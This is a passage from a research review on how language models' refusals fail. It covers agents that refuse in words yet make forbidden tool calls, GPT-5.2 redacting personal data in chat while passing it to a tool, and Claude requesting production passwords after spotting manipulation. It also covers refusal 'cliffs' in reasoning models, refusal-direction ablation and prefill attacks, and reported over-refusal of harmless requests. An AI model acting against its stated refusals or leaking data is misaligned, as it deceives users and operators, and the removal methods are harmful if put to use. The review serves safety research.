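| GLM-4.7 | 77 | 40 | 85 | 7 | 4 | 8 |

A model that never refuses in words can't have a gap, so a low gap rate isn't necessarily a good sign. A more useful measure is the share of written refusals that came with an attempted forbidden call. Under the tool-encouraging prompt, GPT-5.2 refused in writing in 266 runs and attempted a forbidden call in 211 of them, or 79%, compared with 7% for Claude. Under the cautious prompt, the share ranged from 1% for Claude to 31% for DeepSeek. There were still 219 gaps across the six models under that prompt, about 5% of the runs.

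Cartagena and Teixeira attribute most of Claude's lead to its avoiding tools. Under the neutral prompt, Claude made no calls in 74% of runs. Among runs with at least one call, each of the six models stayed within the rules only 11% to 24% of the time. But this comparison is unfair to Claude, because in four of the six fields any call to a data tool counts as forbidden. Looking only at runs with a call therefore leaves out most of the runs in which a model did the right thing.

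The benchmark scores the final message, which the model writes after its tool calls have finished. A model could therefore look up a record, notice that it is sensitive and decline to share it. Cartagena and Teixeira count this as a failure because the lookup itself was forbidden, which is reasonable for patient records. But it means that the gap figures include both agents that did what they said they wouldn't do and agents that looked up information and then withheld it.

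In a clearer mismatch, GPT-5.2 sometimes wrote "[REDACTED]" in place of personal data in its message while putting the real data in a tool call. Cartagena and Teixeira consider this their best behavioural evidence for two pathways. A single decision process could also produce this behaviour by treating the tool as an authorised recipient and the chat window as a public one.

They also argue that safety instructions affect the text more readily than the calls, but their own table shows a large effect on calls. In GPT-5.2, the cautious prompt cut forbidden calls from 69% of runs to 27%. A few sentences about authorisation wouldn't do that if the pathways for text and calls were fully separate.

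### The same request with and without tools

*Behavior Beyond Text* compares how a model responds to a request in chat and how it responds when it has tools. Its 2,304 prompts cover finance, healthcare, education and law, and half are harmless. Each request comes in three versions: one for chat, an ordinary one with tools, and an adversarial one with tools. This gives 384 harmful requests in all three versions. The main measure is:

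divergence = requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe call with tools / all requests refused in chat

| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Divergence, ordinary wording | Divergence, adversarial wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 66% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 23% |
| Command R7B | 67% | 10% | 10% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 11% |

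Qwen and Llama refused about equally often in chat, but Qwen's divergence was more than twice Llama's. Most of the divergence was already there with ordinary wording, so adversarial wording mattered less than the tools did.

These figures aren't comparable with the GAP rates because the model doesn't have to refuse in words during the run with tools. Some runs did contain both a refusal in words and a tool call. In one, Gemma told a user that it wouldn't actually run a search for a privileged legal file, but the log recorded a call for that search. Gemma had offered to demonstrate how it would use the tool and described the call as simulated, so the software may have recorded an illustration as a real call. The result would be just as bad for anyone running such an agent, but the model would have failed to separate examples from actions rather than failed to refuse.

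Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, found an even larger difference in simulated financial transactions. Two models followed every rule when they could only write text, but broke the same rules in up to 85% of cases when they could act.

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, the tool versions asked the model to use particular tools, so the wording changed along with the tools. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* separates the steps better by keeping each harmful task from AgentHarm the same and changing only the instructions and tools around it. The table shows refusal rates in three of the settings.

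| Model | No tools | Tools visible, but told to answer in prose | Told to use the tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 97% | 79% | 54% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97% | 81% | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94% | 55% | 10% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89% | 72% | 61% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 73% | 64% | 45% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 94% | 87% | 78% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 95% | 86% | 67% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 100% | 89% | 79% |

Refusals fell in every model when the tools were visible, even though the prompt asked for prose. A system prompt that described the model as an agent but gave it no tools had a small and inconsistent effect. The size of the drop in refusals is uncertain because the researchers measured refusal differently with and without tools. They had a judge model decide whether the text was a refusal when there were no tools, and checked whether the model had called the harmful function when there were.

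### Whether the model still registers the harm

The tool mediation study provides evidence against the idea that tools lower refusals by making models represent requests as less harmful. A harmfulness direction computed from chat prompts still separated harmful from harmless requests when tools were present, with an AUC between 0.76 and 0.91. Adding tools shifted the models' internal states along this direction, but no more than along typical random directions.

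The relationship between harm and refusal changed more. In chat, the models refused even requests with fairly low harm scores, but with tools they mostly refused only those with much higher scores. Among the third of harmful requests with the lowest scores, refusal rates in the two settings differed by 43 to 98 percentage points. A realistic test also suggests that a model can recognise harm and act anyway. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, October 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 often called an attack harmful when asked about it separately, yet carried it out.

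The study also looked for neurons that contribute more to the harm signal in one setting than in the other. In all seven models that could be compared, ablating the tool neurons weakened the harm signal in the tool setting more than ablating the chat neurons did, and the reverse was true in chat. The study didn't find the same consistent split among attention heads. The neuron results suggest that models register harm in partly different ways in the two settings. They don't show that refusal is controlled separately in each, because the study measured the harm signal in this test, not refusals.

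### Pressure from the format

Software usually describes tools to a model in a schema, a nested, machine-readable format that lists each tool's name, purpose and inputs. In *Tool Specifications Matter*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this format weakens refusal regardless of what the tools do. They computed a refusal direction from chat prompts and measured how well it separated harmful from harmless requests when they added various things to the prompt. The table gives the AUC.

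| Prompt | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, no tools | 0.927 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| Tools in a schema | 0.740 | 0.786 | 0.815 |
| The same tools described in plain text | 0.885 | 0.845 | 0.898 |
| A schema filled with nonsense words | 0.776 | 0.770 | 0.827 |

The schema format caused most of the loss of separation. Describing tools in plain text, such as "send_email(to, body): sends an email", restored much of it. A schema for meaningless tools reduced the separation almost as much as one for real tools. Making a chat prompt equally long had only a small effect.

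Part of the drop occurs because some of the information remains but lies along a different direction. In Llama, a direction computed from prompts with tools separated the requests with an AUC of 0.834, compared with 0.740 for the direction from chat.

Pan and colleagues then took the average change in the model's state when a schema replaced a plain description, and steered the model in the opposite direction. This produced fewer harmful tool calls and more valid refusals. They also built a safeguard that first asks the model to judge a request with the tools described in plain text, and supplies the schema only if the model approves. Across four models, the safeguard raised the average refusal rate for harmful requests from 23.8% to 70.6%. A comparison that kept the schema during the judgement showed that the extra check alone didn't account for the gain.

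Tool-use training may explain this effect. Pan and colleagues suggest that models learn to associate schemas with acting, because a schema usually comes before a call in the training data. They didn't test this explanation.

*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* describes a similar effect without tools, using multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security. Llama-3.1-8B's refusals usually began with "I". For questions that the model usually refused in open form, the probability of "I" as the first word was about 0.5 when the prompt gave only the question and its options. Telling the model that it was answering a multiple-choice question left the probability at 0.34 or more. Telling it to answer with a single letter cut the probability to about 0.05.

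The drop partly reflects the model following instructions, since an instruction to write one letter would make any other opening unlikely. Llama's internal state before it wrote anything is more informative. At layer 11, the cosine between that state and the refusal direction was 0.11 to 0.12 for the open questions and under 0.04 for the same questions in multiple-choice form. Harmless requests scored about 0.03, so the refusal signal was nearly absent in the multiple-choice form.

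The researchers also ablated ten attention heads that promote the answer letters. This raised the probability of "I" from less than 0.01 to about 0.05, while ablating random heads in the same layers had little effect. So choosing a letter seems to compete with refusing in Llama, but reducing that competition restored only a little of the refusal. In Qwen3-8B, the same ablation didn't bring refusal back.

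### Restoring the signal and training on text

If tools only weaken a refusal signal that controls both text and calls, restoring the signal should stop the unsafe calls. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, the signal was weaker with tools than in chat for all five models except Llama-3.1-70B. A weaker signal predicted an unsafe call in all five, with an AUC of 0.76 to 0.86. The researchers then used activation patching to reset the signal to its value on the matching chat request.

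The patch stopped only 13% of the unsafe calls in Llama, 20% in Mistral, 24% in Qwen and 34% in Command R7B. It stopped 90% in Gemma, but Gemma had made unsafe calls on only 13% of the prompts. When the patch worked, the model usually made no call instead of a safer one. Of the calls the patched models still made, 80% to 96% were unsafe.

The direction was imperfect, so the small effect doesn't prove that something else controls the calls. Removing the direction made Qwen and Gemma refuse more harmful chat requests instead of fewer. Command R7B's direction was the only one to pass a standard check that removing it leaves the model's predictions on harmless prompts mostly unchanged. The refusal signal could also be spread over several directions, in which case it could control the calls even if patching one direction had little effect.

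Nawal and colleagues steered seven models along a direction for written refusal. In a pilot, they also tested the link between text and tool calls by fine-tuning each model on 80 harmful requests with short written refusals and 80 harmless requests with ordinary answers. The training data contained no tools. The table gives the results, with steering effects measured relative to a random direction.

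| Model | Harmful calls that came with a written refusal | Effect of steering on harmful calls, in points | Harmful requests that led to a call, before and after training | Harmless requests that led to a call after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.5% | −5.8 | 70.3% → 50.7% | 99.0% |
| Hermes-3-8B | 44.0% | −33.3 | 84.5% → 29.7% | 94.9% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 46.6% | −71.4 | 89.9% → 28.4% | 95.9% |
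| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.2% | +11.9 | 69.6% → 99.0% | 100.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 23.7% | Inconclusive | 64.2% → 28.0% | 80.7% |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 27.5% | Inconclusive | 44.3% → 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.0% | Inconclusive | 7.8% → 0.0% | 0.0% |

Steering changed the tool calls in every model where the test could detect a change. In the other three models, either random steering already pushed the call rate to its limit or the model hardly ever called the tool. The steering direction came from written refusals in conversations without tools, so this is good evidence that a shared mechanism partly controls both text and tool calls.

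The training results support the same conclusion. In the first three models in the table, training on written refusals greatly reduced harmful calls, although between 28% and 51% of harmful requests still led to one. Nearly all harmless requests still led to a call. The training failed in other models. Granite and Mistral-7B stopped calling the tool even for harmless requests, and Qwen produced repeated tool-call tokens. The pilot used only one recipe and one random seed.

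If separate controls caused the mismatches, the models with the most mismatches should respond least when researchers steer them towards written refusal. But Hermes and Mistral-Nemo, which often refused in words while making the call, responded far more than Llama-3.1-8B, which did so less often. This evidence is only suggestive, because it covers a few models and Nawal and colleagues chose the steering strength separately for each. Qwen2.5-7B is also an exception to the pattern, since it had almost as many mismatches as Hermes and Mistral-Nemo, but steering made it call more.

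### Separate control or a weakened signal

The intervention results best fit the view that format puts pressure on a refusal signal that text and tool calls partly share. Pan and colleagues changed how often models refused by changing only the format of the tool descriptions, and steering against the schema's effect had a similar result. Training a model on refusals written without any tools in view can also reduce its harmful calls, which fully separate controls for text and tool calls wouldn't explain. But restoring the refusal signal usually fails, and steering has opposite effects in different models, so a single shared control doesn't account for the results either.

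The order of the output may add to the problem. In Nawal and colleagues' mismatched turns, the refusal came after the call, too late to stop it. A single refusal signal could produce this pattern if it were too weak at the start of the turn and recovered once the model began to write prose. But order can't explain every case. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *When Saying "No" Is Not Enough*, found that agents could go on proposing unsafe actions after they had refused, even when the system blocked those actions.

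A model may also judge a request differently when it has tools, recognising that the request is harmful but deciding that making the call is still acceptable. Cartagena and Teixeira used keywords to sort the runs in which models made forbidden calls. In 222 of Claude's 254 such runs, Claude acknowledged a risk in its written reasoning and then justified going ahead. In one, it identified an attempt to manipulate it and resolved not to help bypass security, but then requested four production passwords and keys, reasoning that the access controls would block anything improper. The keyword method is rough. The patching and steering experiments can't test this explanation because they used models that answered without first reasoning in writing.

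## Reasoning models that lean towards refusing and then answer

A reasoning model writes out its thinking before it replies, between special tokens that mark its start and end. It generates this reasoning trace and the answer as one stream of tokens, so the answer depends on both the trace and the prompt. The model can therefore lean towards refusing in the trace and still comply in the answer. For example, when asked for the code word, a model might reason that the operator has forbidden it to share "heron" and that it should decline, then answer, "The code word is heron."

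### A refusal signal that drops before the answer

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, studied ten open reasoning models with a probe for refusal. At any token, the probe turns the model's internal state h into a probability:

refusal score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

The probe learns w and b from examples. The score is 0.88 when w · h + b is 2 and 0.12 when it is −2. Yin and colleagues trained the probe on final-layer states at the last token before the answer, using harmful requests that the model refused and harmless ones that it answered. It classified more than 95% of the validation examples correctly. They then applied it to every token of the prompt and the reasoning.

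In models that did badly on safety tests, the score rose as the model reasoned and levelled off at a high value, about the same as in safer models of the same family. It then fell sharply over the last few tokens, the fixed markers that close the reasoning. Yin and colleagues call this drop the refusal cliff. They studied it most closely in R1-Distill-Llama-8B and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, two small models that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of its large R1 model. Qwen3-Thinking and Phi-4-Reasoning, which did better on the safety tests, showed little or no drop. When the researchers cut the reasoning short and inserted the closing markers early, the drop shrank and the models refused more often.

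The closing markers are the same for every request, but the refusal score drops only with harmful ones. Yin and colleagues inferred that some attention heads bring in information from the earlier text that lowers the score. They ran the probe on each head's output separately and found a small number of heads, mostly in the deeper layers, that pushed strongly against refusal. Switching off the heads selected by a 3% threshold cut harmful answers to below 10%. A separate classifier judged those answers, so the result doesn't depend on the probe being right. The paper doesn't describe switching off the same number of random heads for comparison, which would make the result more convincing.

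For a more practical remedy, they fine-tuned the models on safe responses to the requests with the largest drops. A request with a plateau of 0.9 and a final score of 0.2 has a drop of 0.7. They chose 700 of the 40,000 examples in WildJailbreak this way. WildJailbreak is a collection of plain and adversarial harmful requests. The table shows how often the fine-tuned models gave harmful answers to the requests in JailbreakBench, which are all plain harmful requests, and to WildJailbreak's adversarial ones.

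| Training examples | Llama-8B, JailbreakBench | Qwen-7B, JailbreakBench | Llama-8B, WildJailbreak | Qwen-7B, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 31.2% | 19.0% | 38.0% |
| All 40,000 | 2.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| 5,616 chosen by a judge model | 4.0% | 1.5% | 6.5% | 1.8% |
| 700 with the largest drops | 5.0% | 3.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% |

The 700 examples produced most of the improvement, and the models lost at most one percentage point on a general knowledge test. But the comparison does not include 700 random examples, so it is unclear how much selecting examples by the size of the drop helped.

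Yin and colleagues also didn't report whether the models refused more harmless requests. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, found that many of the other safety training methods they tested on reasoning models increased such refusals. One method cut Qwen3-8B's compliance with harmful requests from 86.9% to 30.9%, but raised its refusals of harmless ones from 6.0% to 44.6%.

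### What the refusal score measures

The high plateau is weaker evidence than the drop. The probe learned to separate refused harmful requests from answered harmless ones, so it could succeed by detecting harm alone. It also learned only from states at the end of the reasoning, so its readings in the middle are extrapolations. A model that represented harm throughout but was never going to refuse could produce the same curve. The probe's score would stay high while the model reasoned about a harmful subject, then fall at the closing markers, where the model's state has to predict the first words of the answer.

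Concern about a request can also occur without any move to refuse it. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) translates a medical model's internal states into words. A safety concern appeared in these translations while the model read 11 of the 14 requests it refused, and none of 20 harmless ones. The same concern appeared for six harmful requests that the model went on to answer. A refusing stance mostly appeared only once the model began to write, and it never appeared for those six.

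Yong and Bach (2026), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, steered a reasoning model, S1.1-7B, while it classified requests as harmful or safe. Steering it away from compliance made it say that it could not assist, while steering it away from perceived harm made it call the request safe. This supports Zhao and colleagues' claim that harmfulness and refusal are separate, and it avoids the problem with Zhao and colleagues' test, where "No" could be either an answer or a refusal.

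Ri and colleagues trained their probe to predict what the model finally did, and they scored it separately on harmful and harmless requests, so detecting harm alone wouldn't have given it a high score. The probe predicted refusal with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.95 across four models, using only the model's state at the first token of the reasoning. The first word itself predicted almost nothing. *First Token Matters* (2026) suggests this is because the deep layers make "Okay" the most likely opening and suppress refusal words, whether or not the model later refuses. So a low probability of "Sorry" at the start of the reasoning doesn't mean the model will comply.

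The early prediction suggests that some models at the cliff may have been likely to comply from the start, rather than losing a refusal. This evidence is indirect because two of the four models come from families in which Yin and colleagues found little or no cliff. Ri and colleagues also found that the states leading to refusal and to compliance were harder to tell apart in the middle of the reasoning than at either end. That is compatible with a cliff, because until the last moment, models that eventually comply would resemble models that refuse.

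### Fixing the reasoning and sampling the answer

*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* tests whether the reasoning trace affects the outcome. For each of 2,446 requests, the researchers had a model write five traces, then sampled five answers from each trace and scored them with StrongREJECT. If a request had just two traces, and every answer scored 0 after one and 1 after the other, the standard deviation would be 0.5 across all the answers but 0 within each trace. The table gives the averages of these two standard deviations over all requests.

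| Model | Standard deviation with only the request fixed | With the trace fixed too |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

These averages overstate the effect of the trace, because a standard deviation from five answers tends to be lower than one from 25. If a model complied once in 25 answers by chance, the standard deviation over all 25 would be 0.20. Four of the five traces would have a standard deviation of 0 and the fifth would have 0.4, for an average of 0.08. The trace would seem to matter even though it had no effect. But chance can't explain the results for some requests, where each trace led almost always to refusal or almost always to compliance.

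A consistent mismatch between reasoning and answer wouldn't show up in these figures. If a trace always leaned towards refusing and the model always complied afterwards, the standard deviation would be zero.

The researchers then looked at the 32 requests per model for which the trace made the most difference, resampling after each sentence. In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the first sentence often settled the outcome. For one request, they fixed that sentence and generated 15 continuations. The average StrongREJECT score was 0.00 after an opening that described the request as someone else's question, and 0.98 after one with nearly the same meaning in which the model took up the question as its own. The same two openings gave 0.13 and 1.00 in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which suggests that both models picked up the association from R1. However, some openings of the second kind led mostly to refusal.

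In GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI trained to reason about its safety policies, the outcome settled more gradually. The researchers suggest that distilled models may copy the form of deliberation without its function. GPT-OSS-20B is also more than twice the size of the distilled models, so size may explain part of the difference.

Ri and colleagues' results are consistent with the outcome being settled early in the reasoning. They cut reasoning traces off after the first fifth and sampled eight answers from each. If q is the share of refusals among those answers, their measure of disagreement is 4q(1 − q), which is 1 when the answers split evenly and 0.19 when 95% agree. The average was below 0.2 in all four models. The trace's opening sentence falls within that first fifth, so this doesn't contradict the finding that traces matter. When they turned reasoning off, though, the majority outcome stayed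 the same for 70% to 97% of requests.

### Why removing the refusal direction works less reliably

Arditi and colleagues largely stopped ordinary chat models from refusing by removing one direction. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* repeats this on four reasoning models, with one direction computed at the end of the prompt and another computed over the reasoning. On 24 requests that all four normally refused, the average StrongREJECT score after removal ranged from 0.29 to 0.89, depending on the model and the direction. The models also usually lost 5% to 30% of their performance on reasoning tests.

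A low score could come from unfinished runs rather than refusals. GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.56 with the end-of-prompt direction removed, but about 40% of its runs never finished and counted as 0. The finished runs must therefore have averaged about 0.94. Removing the direction ended refusal, but it also often kept the model from finishing.

In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for the cases where refusal survived. They steered R1-Distill-Llama-8B away from refusal on 100 harmful requests that it normally refused, and varied the reasoning before the answer.

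| Reasoning before the answer | Steering during the answer | Complied |
|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 0% |
| Original | Yes | 39% |
| None | Yes | 70% |
| Rewritten by the model under steering | Yes | 94% |
| Rewritten by the model under steering | No | 48% |

With the original reasoning in place, the model can keep attending to arguments for refusing, which counteracts the steering. Even without steering, the rewritten text turned nearly half of the refusals into compliance (last row). The table has no condition with the reasoning removed and no steering, so part of the rise from 39% to 70% may come from removing the reasoning alone.

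That rise seems to conflict with Yin and colleagues' finding that shorter reasoning led to more refusals. The results probably differ because of the requests. Yang and colleagues used only requests that the model refused after reasoning, so the reasoning they removed had supported a refusal. Yin and colleagues studied models that often complied after reasoning, so cutting it short could remove text that led to compliance. The effect of reasoning on refusal seems to depend on its content.

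### Harm, refusal and mismatch in GPT-OSS-120B

*A Case Study of How Intuition and Reasoning Interact in Language Models* examines a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, by steering it and replacing its reasoning. It identifies three separable directions, which it calls vectors.

The harmful vector tracks how harmful a request seems before the model starts to reason. Steering along it shifted behaviour smoothly, though strong steering damaged the model's abilities.

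The refusal vector had the highest linear separability of the three, but steering with it sent the model into endless deliberation. A model in that state withholds the content without declining, so counting only harmful answers would make the intervention look successful. Yin and colleagues' probe may have the same problem, because a direction can predict refusal very well and still be a poor way to control it.

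The mismatch vector tracks whether the reasoning fits the prompt. Steering it down made the model comply abruptly, while steering it up produced self-doubt and circular reasoning. The researchers conclude that this vector affects how much the model relies on its own reasoning. In their account, refusal depends on an initial sense of harm, the written reasoning, and a link that determines whether the second can override the first.

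This account works best when the initial signal and the reasoning disagree. It explains less about a refusal cliff, where both appear to favour refusing but the model answers anyway.

Reblitz-Richardson also found that deliberation affects whether GPT-OSS refuses. Arguments could make it comply with requests it would otherwise have refused, and could also make it refuse harmless requests.

### How close this comes to refusal then compliance

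A model at a refusal cliff may never decline in words, unlike a model that refuses and then complies. The refusal score measures only the model's internal state, and the answer may comply from its first word. Yin and colleagues explicitly excluded "fake refusals" from their analysis. Their results therefore don't show that a model controls the refusal phrase and the withholding separately, because a plainly compliant answer has neither.

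A trace that states a decision to decline, followed by an answer that complies, would be a closer match. In *Chain of Risk*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested 15 reasoning models on about 41,000 prompts each and found that safe-looking reasoning led to a seriously unsafe answer in 0.03% to 1.69% of cases. This is related but not the same, because reasoning can look safe without containing any decision to refuse, as when a model misunderstands the request.

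A model can also abandon a refusal partway through its reasoning. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2026) describes models that recognise harmful intent and then override that judgement in later steps. Yong and Bach saw this after training models only on maths or code, and some of the models invented innocent motives for the user. By the time such a model answers, its reasoning supports helping, so the answer is consistent with the reasoning.

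Even a clear decision in the trace may have little influence on the answer. Ri and colleagues found that between 15% and 34% of traces switched at least once between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance. When they sampled 100 answers from just before each switch and 100 from just after it, between 71% and 92% of the switches made no significant difference to the answers. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports a different mismatch, in which models act on misaligned reasoning while giving explanations that look aligned. So when a trace favours refusing and the answer complies, the model may have abandoned a real decision to refuse, or the trace may never have reflected what determined the answer.

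In the reverse mismatch, the content appears in the reasoning but not in the answer, as with the passwords in Gemini's reasoning summaries. *K2-V2* (2025), a report on an open model, describes a similar leak, which sometimes happened while the model was checking whether a user had entered the right password. *Beyond Safe Answers* (2026) reports unsafe reasoning behind a safe answer in 25.2% of responses to StrongREJECT's requests. In Li and colleagues' broader set of prompts, the rate ranged from 0.02% to 3.05%.

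A warning followed by an answer can also look like a refusal followed by compliance. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* includes a sample answer from Qwen3-8B with its refusal direction removed. The answer opens with a warning that the requested act is illegal in many places, then gives a guide labelled hypothetical and not recommended. StrongREJECT scored it 0.99. In Rao and colleagues' terms, this is disclaimer compliance, because the model warns the user instead of declining. With the direction intact, the same model said it was unable to assist and gave no such guide. Removing the direction took away both the refusal phrase and the withholding, so this example gives no evidence that the two are controlled separately.

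## Training on what the answer contains

Ordinary refusal training gives a model little practice beyond the first few words of an answer. One remedy is to train on the rest of the answer, either by adding examples that start from points ordinary training never reaches or by scoring everything the model writes. If this works, the model should withhold content even when its opening words don't determine whether it will comply. The most relevant test checks whether a model that begins with a refusal goes on to help anyway, but few of the researchers who developed these methods have run it.

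### Recovery examples

Qi and colleagues built training examples in which an answer starts to help and then refuses. In the code word case, such an answer might read, "The code word I can't share that."

The researchers collected 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. The refusals came from Llama-2-7B-Chat, and the harmful answers from a copy whose safety training the researchers had undone. To keep the model useful, they also included harmless requests with the model's own original answers. They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat to minimise:

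loss = 0.2 × average of −ln P(refusal | harmful request, first k tokens of the harmful answer) + 0.8 × average of −ln P(original answer | harmless request)

Half the time k was 0, which gives an ordinary refusal with no harmful text before it. Otherwise k was picked at random from 1 to 100. The loss covers only the refusal, so the model learns to refuse after the harmful words without learning to write them.

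The table shows how often the model gave a harmful answer when the researchers fixed its first tokens to be harmful.

| Harmful tokens already in place | Original model | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

The training also helped when nobody set the answer's opening words. Under varied sampling settings, the share of harmful answers fell from 54.9% to 11.3%. The model did slightly worse on a general test of instruction following, where its win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. But the researchers counted an answer as harmful only if GPT-4 rated it 5 on a harmfulness scale of 1 to 5, so some of the "safe" answers may have included part of the harmful content.

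Recovery training did less well in later tests. Zhang and colleagues gave a recovery-trained Gemma-2-9B the first 500 tokens of a harmful answer, five times the longest opening used in the original training method. It refused 47% to 61% of the time, depending on the benchmark, while the ordinary Gemma almost never refused. But when start-of-turn tokens were inserted into the ordinary model's answer, it refused 79% to 94% of the time without any retraining. Recovery training had therefore taught Gemma to act on only part of the harm it could already detect.

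The gains were also easily lost. Fifty steps of fine-tuning on ordinary instructions cut the recovery-trained model's refusal rate at 100 harmful tokens from 90% to 10%. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) proposes a way to restore this kind of protection after fine-tuning, but prefills still succeeded 44.5% of the time. Zhang and colleagues also found that recovery training made models refuse more harmless requests.

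Neither Qi et al. nor Zhang et al. tested a recovery-trained model on answers that open with a refusal. Zhang et al.'s phrase search would also have missed a model that wrote "I cannot" and then resumed the harmful answer, because it would have counted that answer as a refusal.

Recovery training might still help when a model refuses and then complies. After "I can't share that. Now, the code word", the model has started a disclosure, much as in a recovery example. But the earlier refusal makes the text different from anything in the training set. A more direct example would be "I can't share that. Now, the code word I can't share that," with the loss applied only to the second refusal. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) is the closest published test, though it concerns training data instead of answers. It reports that its method for preserving safety during fine-tuning still worked when harmful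 training examples began with a refusal phrase.

### Rewarding helpfulness and safety together

Recovery examples still teach the model to produce a refusal. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give as much help as its safety policy allows. OpenAI judged each answer by what it contained, whether or not the model declined.

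Training begins with a supervised stage. A reasoning model receives a request together with the written policy for that kind of request, reasons about the policy and answers. A judge model then removes unsafe answers. The training examples keep the reasoning and the answer but leave out the policy text, so the new model has to learn the policy itself. For each request, the example answer takes one of three forms:

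- a direct answer, if the request is harmless
- a safe completion, which gives general guidance without usable detail, if the policy restricts the subject but doesn't forbid it
- a refusal with a brief reason and alternatives, if the model can't safely help even in part

The second stage uses rewards. One scoring model rates the final answer's safety, s, from 0 for a severe violation to 1 for full compliance with the policy, with intermediate values for minor violations. Another rates its helpfulness, h, also from 0 to 1. An answer can earn helpfulness by doing what the user asked, or indirectly by explaining a refusal well and suggesting something else. The reward is:

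r = h × s

Suppose the operator forbids the model to reveal the code word but lets it explain how staff obtain it. The scores below are invented.

| Reply | h | s | Reward h × s | Reward for a refusal phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm sorry, I can't tell you that the code word is heron. Your manager can help with access." | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 1 |
| "I can't share that." | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 1 |
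| "I can't share that, but it's a bird." | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 1 |
| "It changes every Monday, and your manager can give you this week's word." | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0 |

A reward for refusal phrases would score the polite leak higher than the safe partial answer. Multiplying the helpfulness and safety scores reverses that order, because a safety score near zero brings the leak's total close to zero, however helpful it is. One weakness of this method is that the bird hint still scores higher than a bare refusal, even though it reveals something, because the penalty for a minor violation is mild and the refusal is so unhelpful.

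The result also depends on the safety score being right. If the scoring model gave the first reply 0.9 for safety because of its apology, that reply's reward would rise to 0.81, the highest in the table. The reward covers only the final answer, so a model that gave the last reply while emailing "heron" to the user would still receive 0.70.

Adding the scores instead of multiplying them would penalise a leak less. *AUDITPLAN* (2026) uses a weighted sum of five terms as its baseline for training a model to plan before it answers. One term penalises leaks of planted secrets, including paraphrased ones, so it could catch a description of a tall grey wading bird. But with equal weights, a reply that scored 0 on the leakage term and 1 on the others would still earn 0.8.

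### Comparing GPT-5 with o3

Yuan and colleagues compared GPT-5's reasoning version with o3, an earlier model that OpenAI had trained to refuse. The two models differ in many other ways, so the researchers also trained a controlled pair that differed only in the safety method. They used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users and sampled four answers to each. A reasoning model sorted the prompts into harmless, malicious and dual-use, where the user's purpose was unclear.

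In the controlled pair, safe-completion training improved safety on dual-use prompts and left it about the same on the other two kinds, apart from a small decline on malicious requests for help with wrongdoing. GPT-5 was safer than o3 on all three kinds, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

Human reviewers broadly agreed. Three to five of them judged each pair of answers to 2,000 prompts about wrongdoing, without seeing OpenAI's policy.

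| Model | Answers rated safe | Comparisons in which its answer was more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled pair, safe-completion training | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 | 90% | 56% |

Unsafe answers also became less severe. On 620 prompts related to dangerous biology, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. One would expect this from a penalty that grows with severity.

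The gains in helpfulness on malicious prompts are less informative. On the automatic scale of 1 to 4, a bare refusal gets 1 by definition and general safety advice gets 2. The controlled model gained more than one point on these prompts, but a model could gain one point just by adding such advice to its refusals.

### Refusals that are supposed to continue

After safe-completion training, a refusal phrase is a less reliable sign that the model has finished answering. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, GPT-5 receives a question about fireworks, apologises, declines to give usable instructions and then offers several paragraphs of general safety advice. A search for refusal phrases would label this a refusal. The response looks like a refusal followed by compliance, but it leaves out the dangerous detail. If OpenAI trained GPT-5 mini the same way, the training might also explain why that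 model, in Jordan's study, often opened with a refusal phrase and then answered.

The longer answer gives the model more chances to leak unsafe content. Yuan and colleagues scored the whole answer, so their scoring should catch a leak that follows a refusal. But they didn't separately score answers that opened with a refusal, so their results can't show how often GPT-5 declined and then gave unsafe content.

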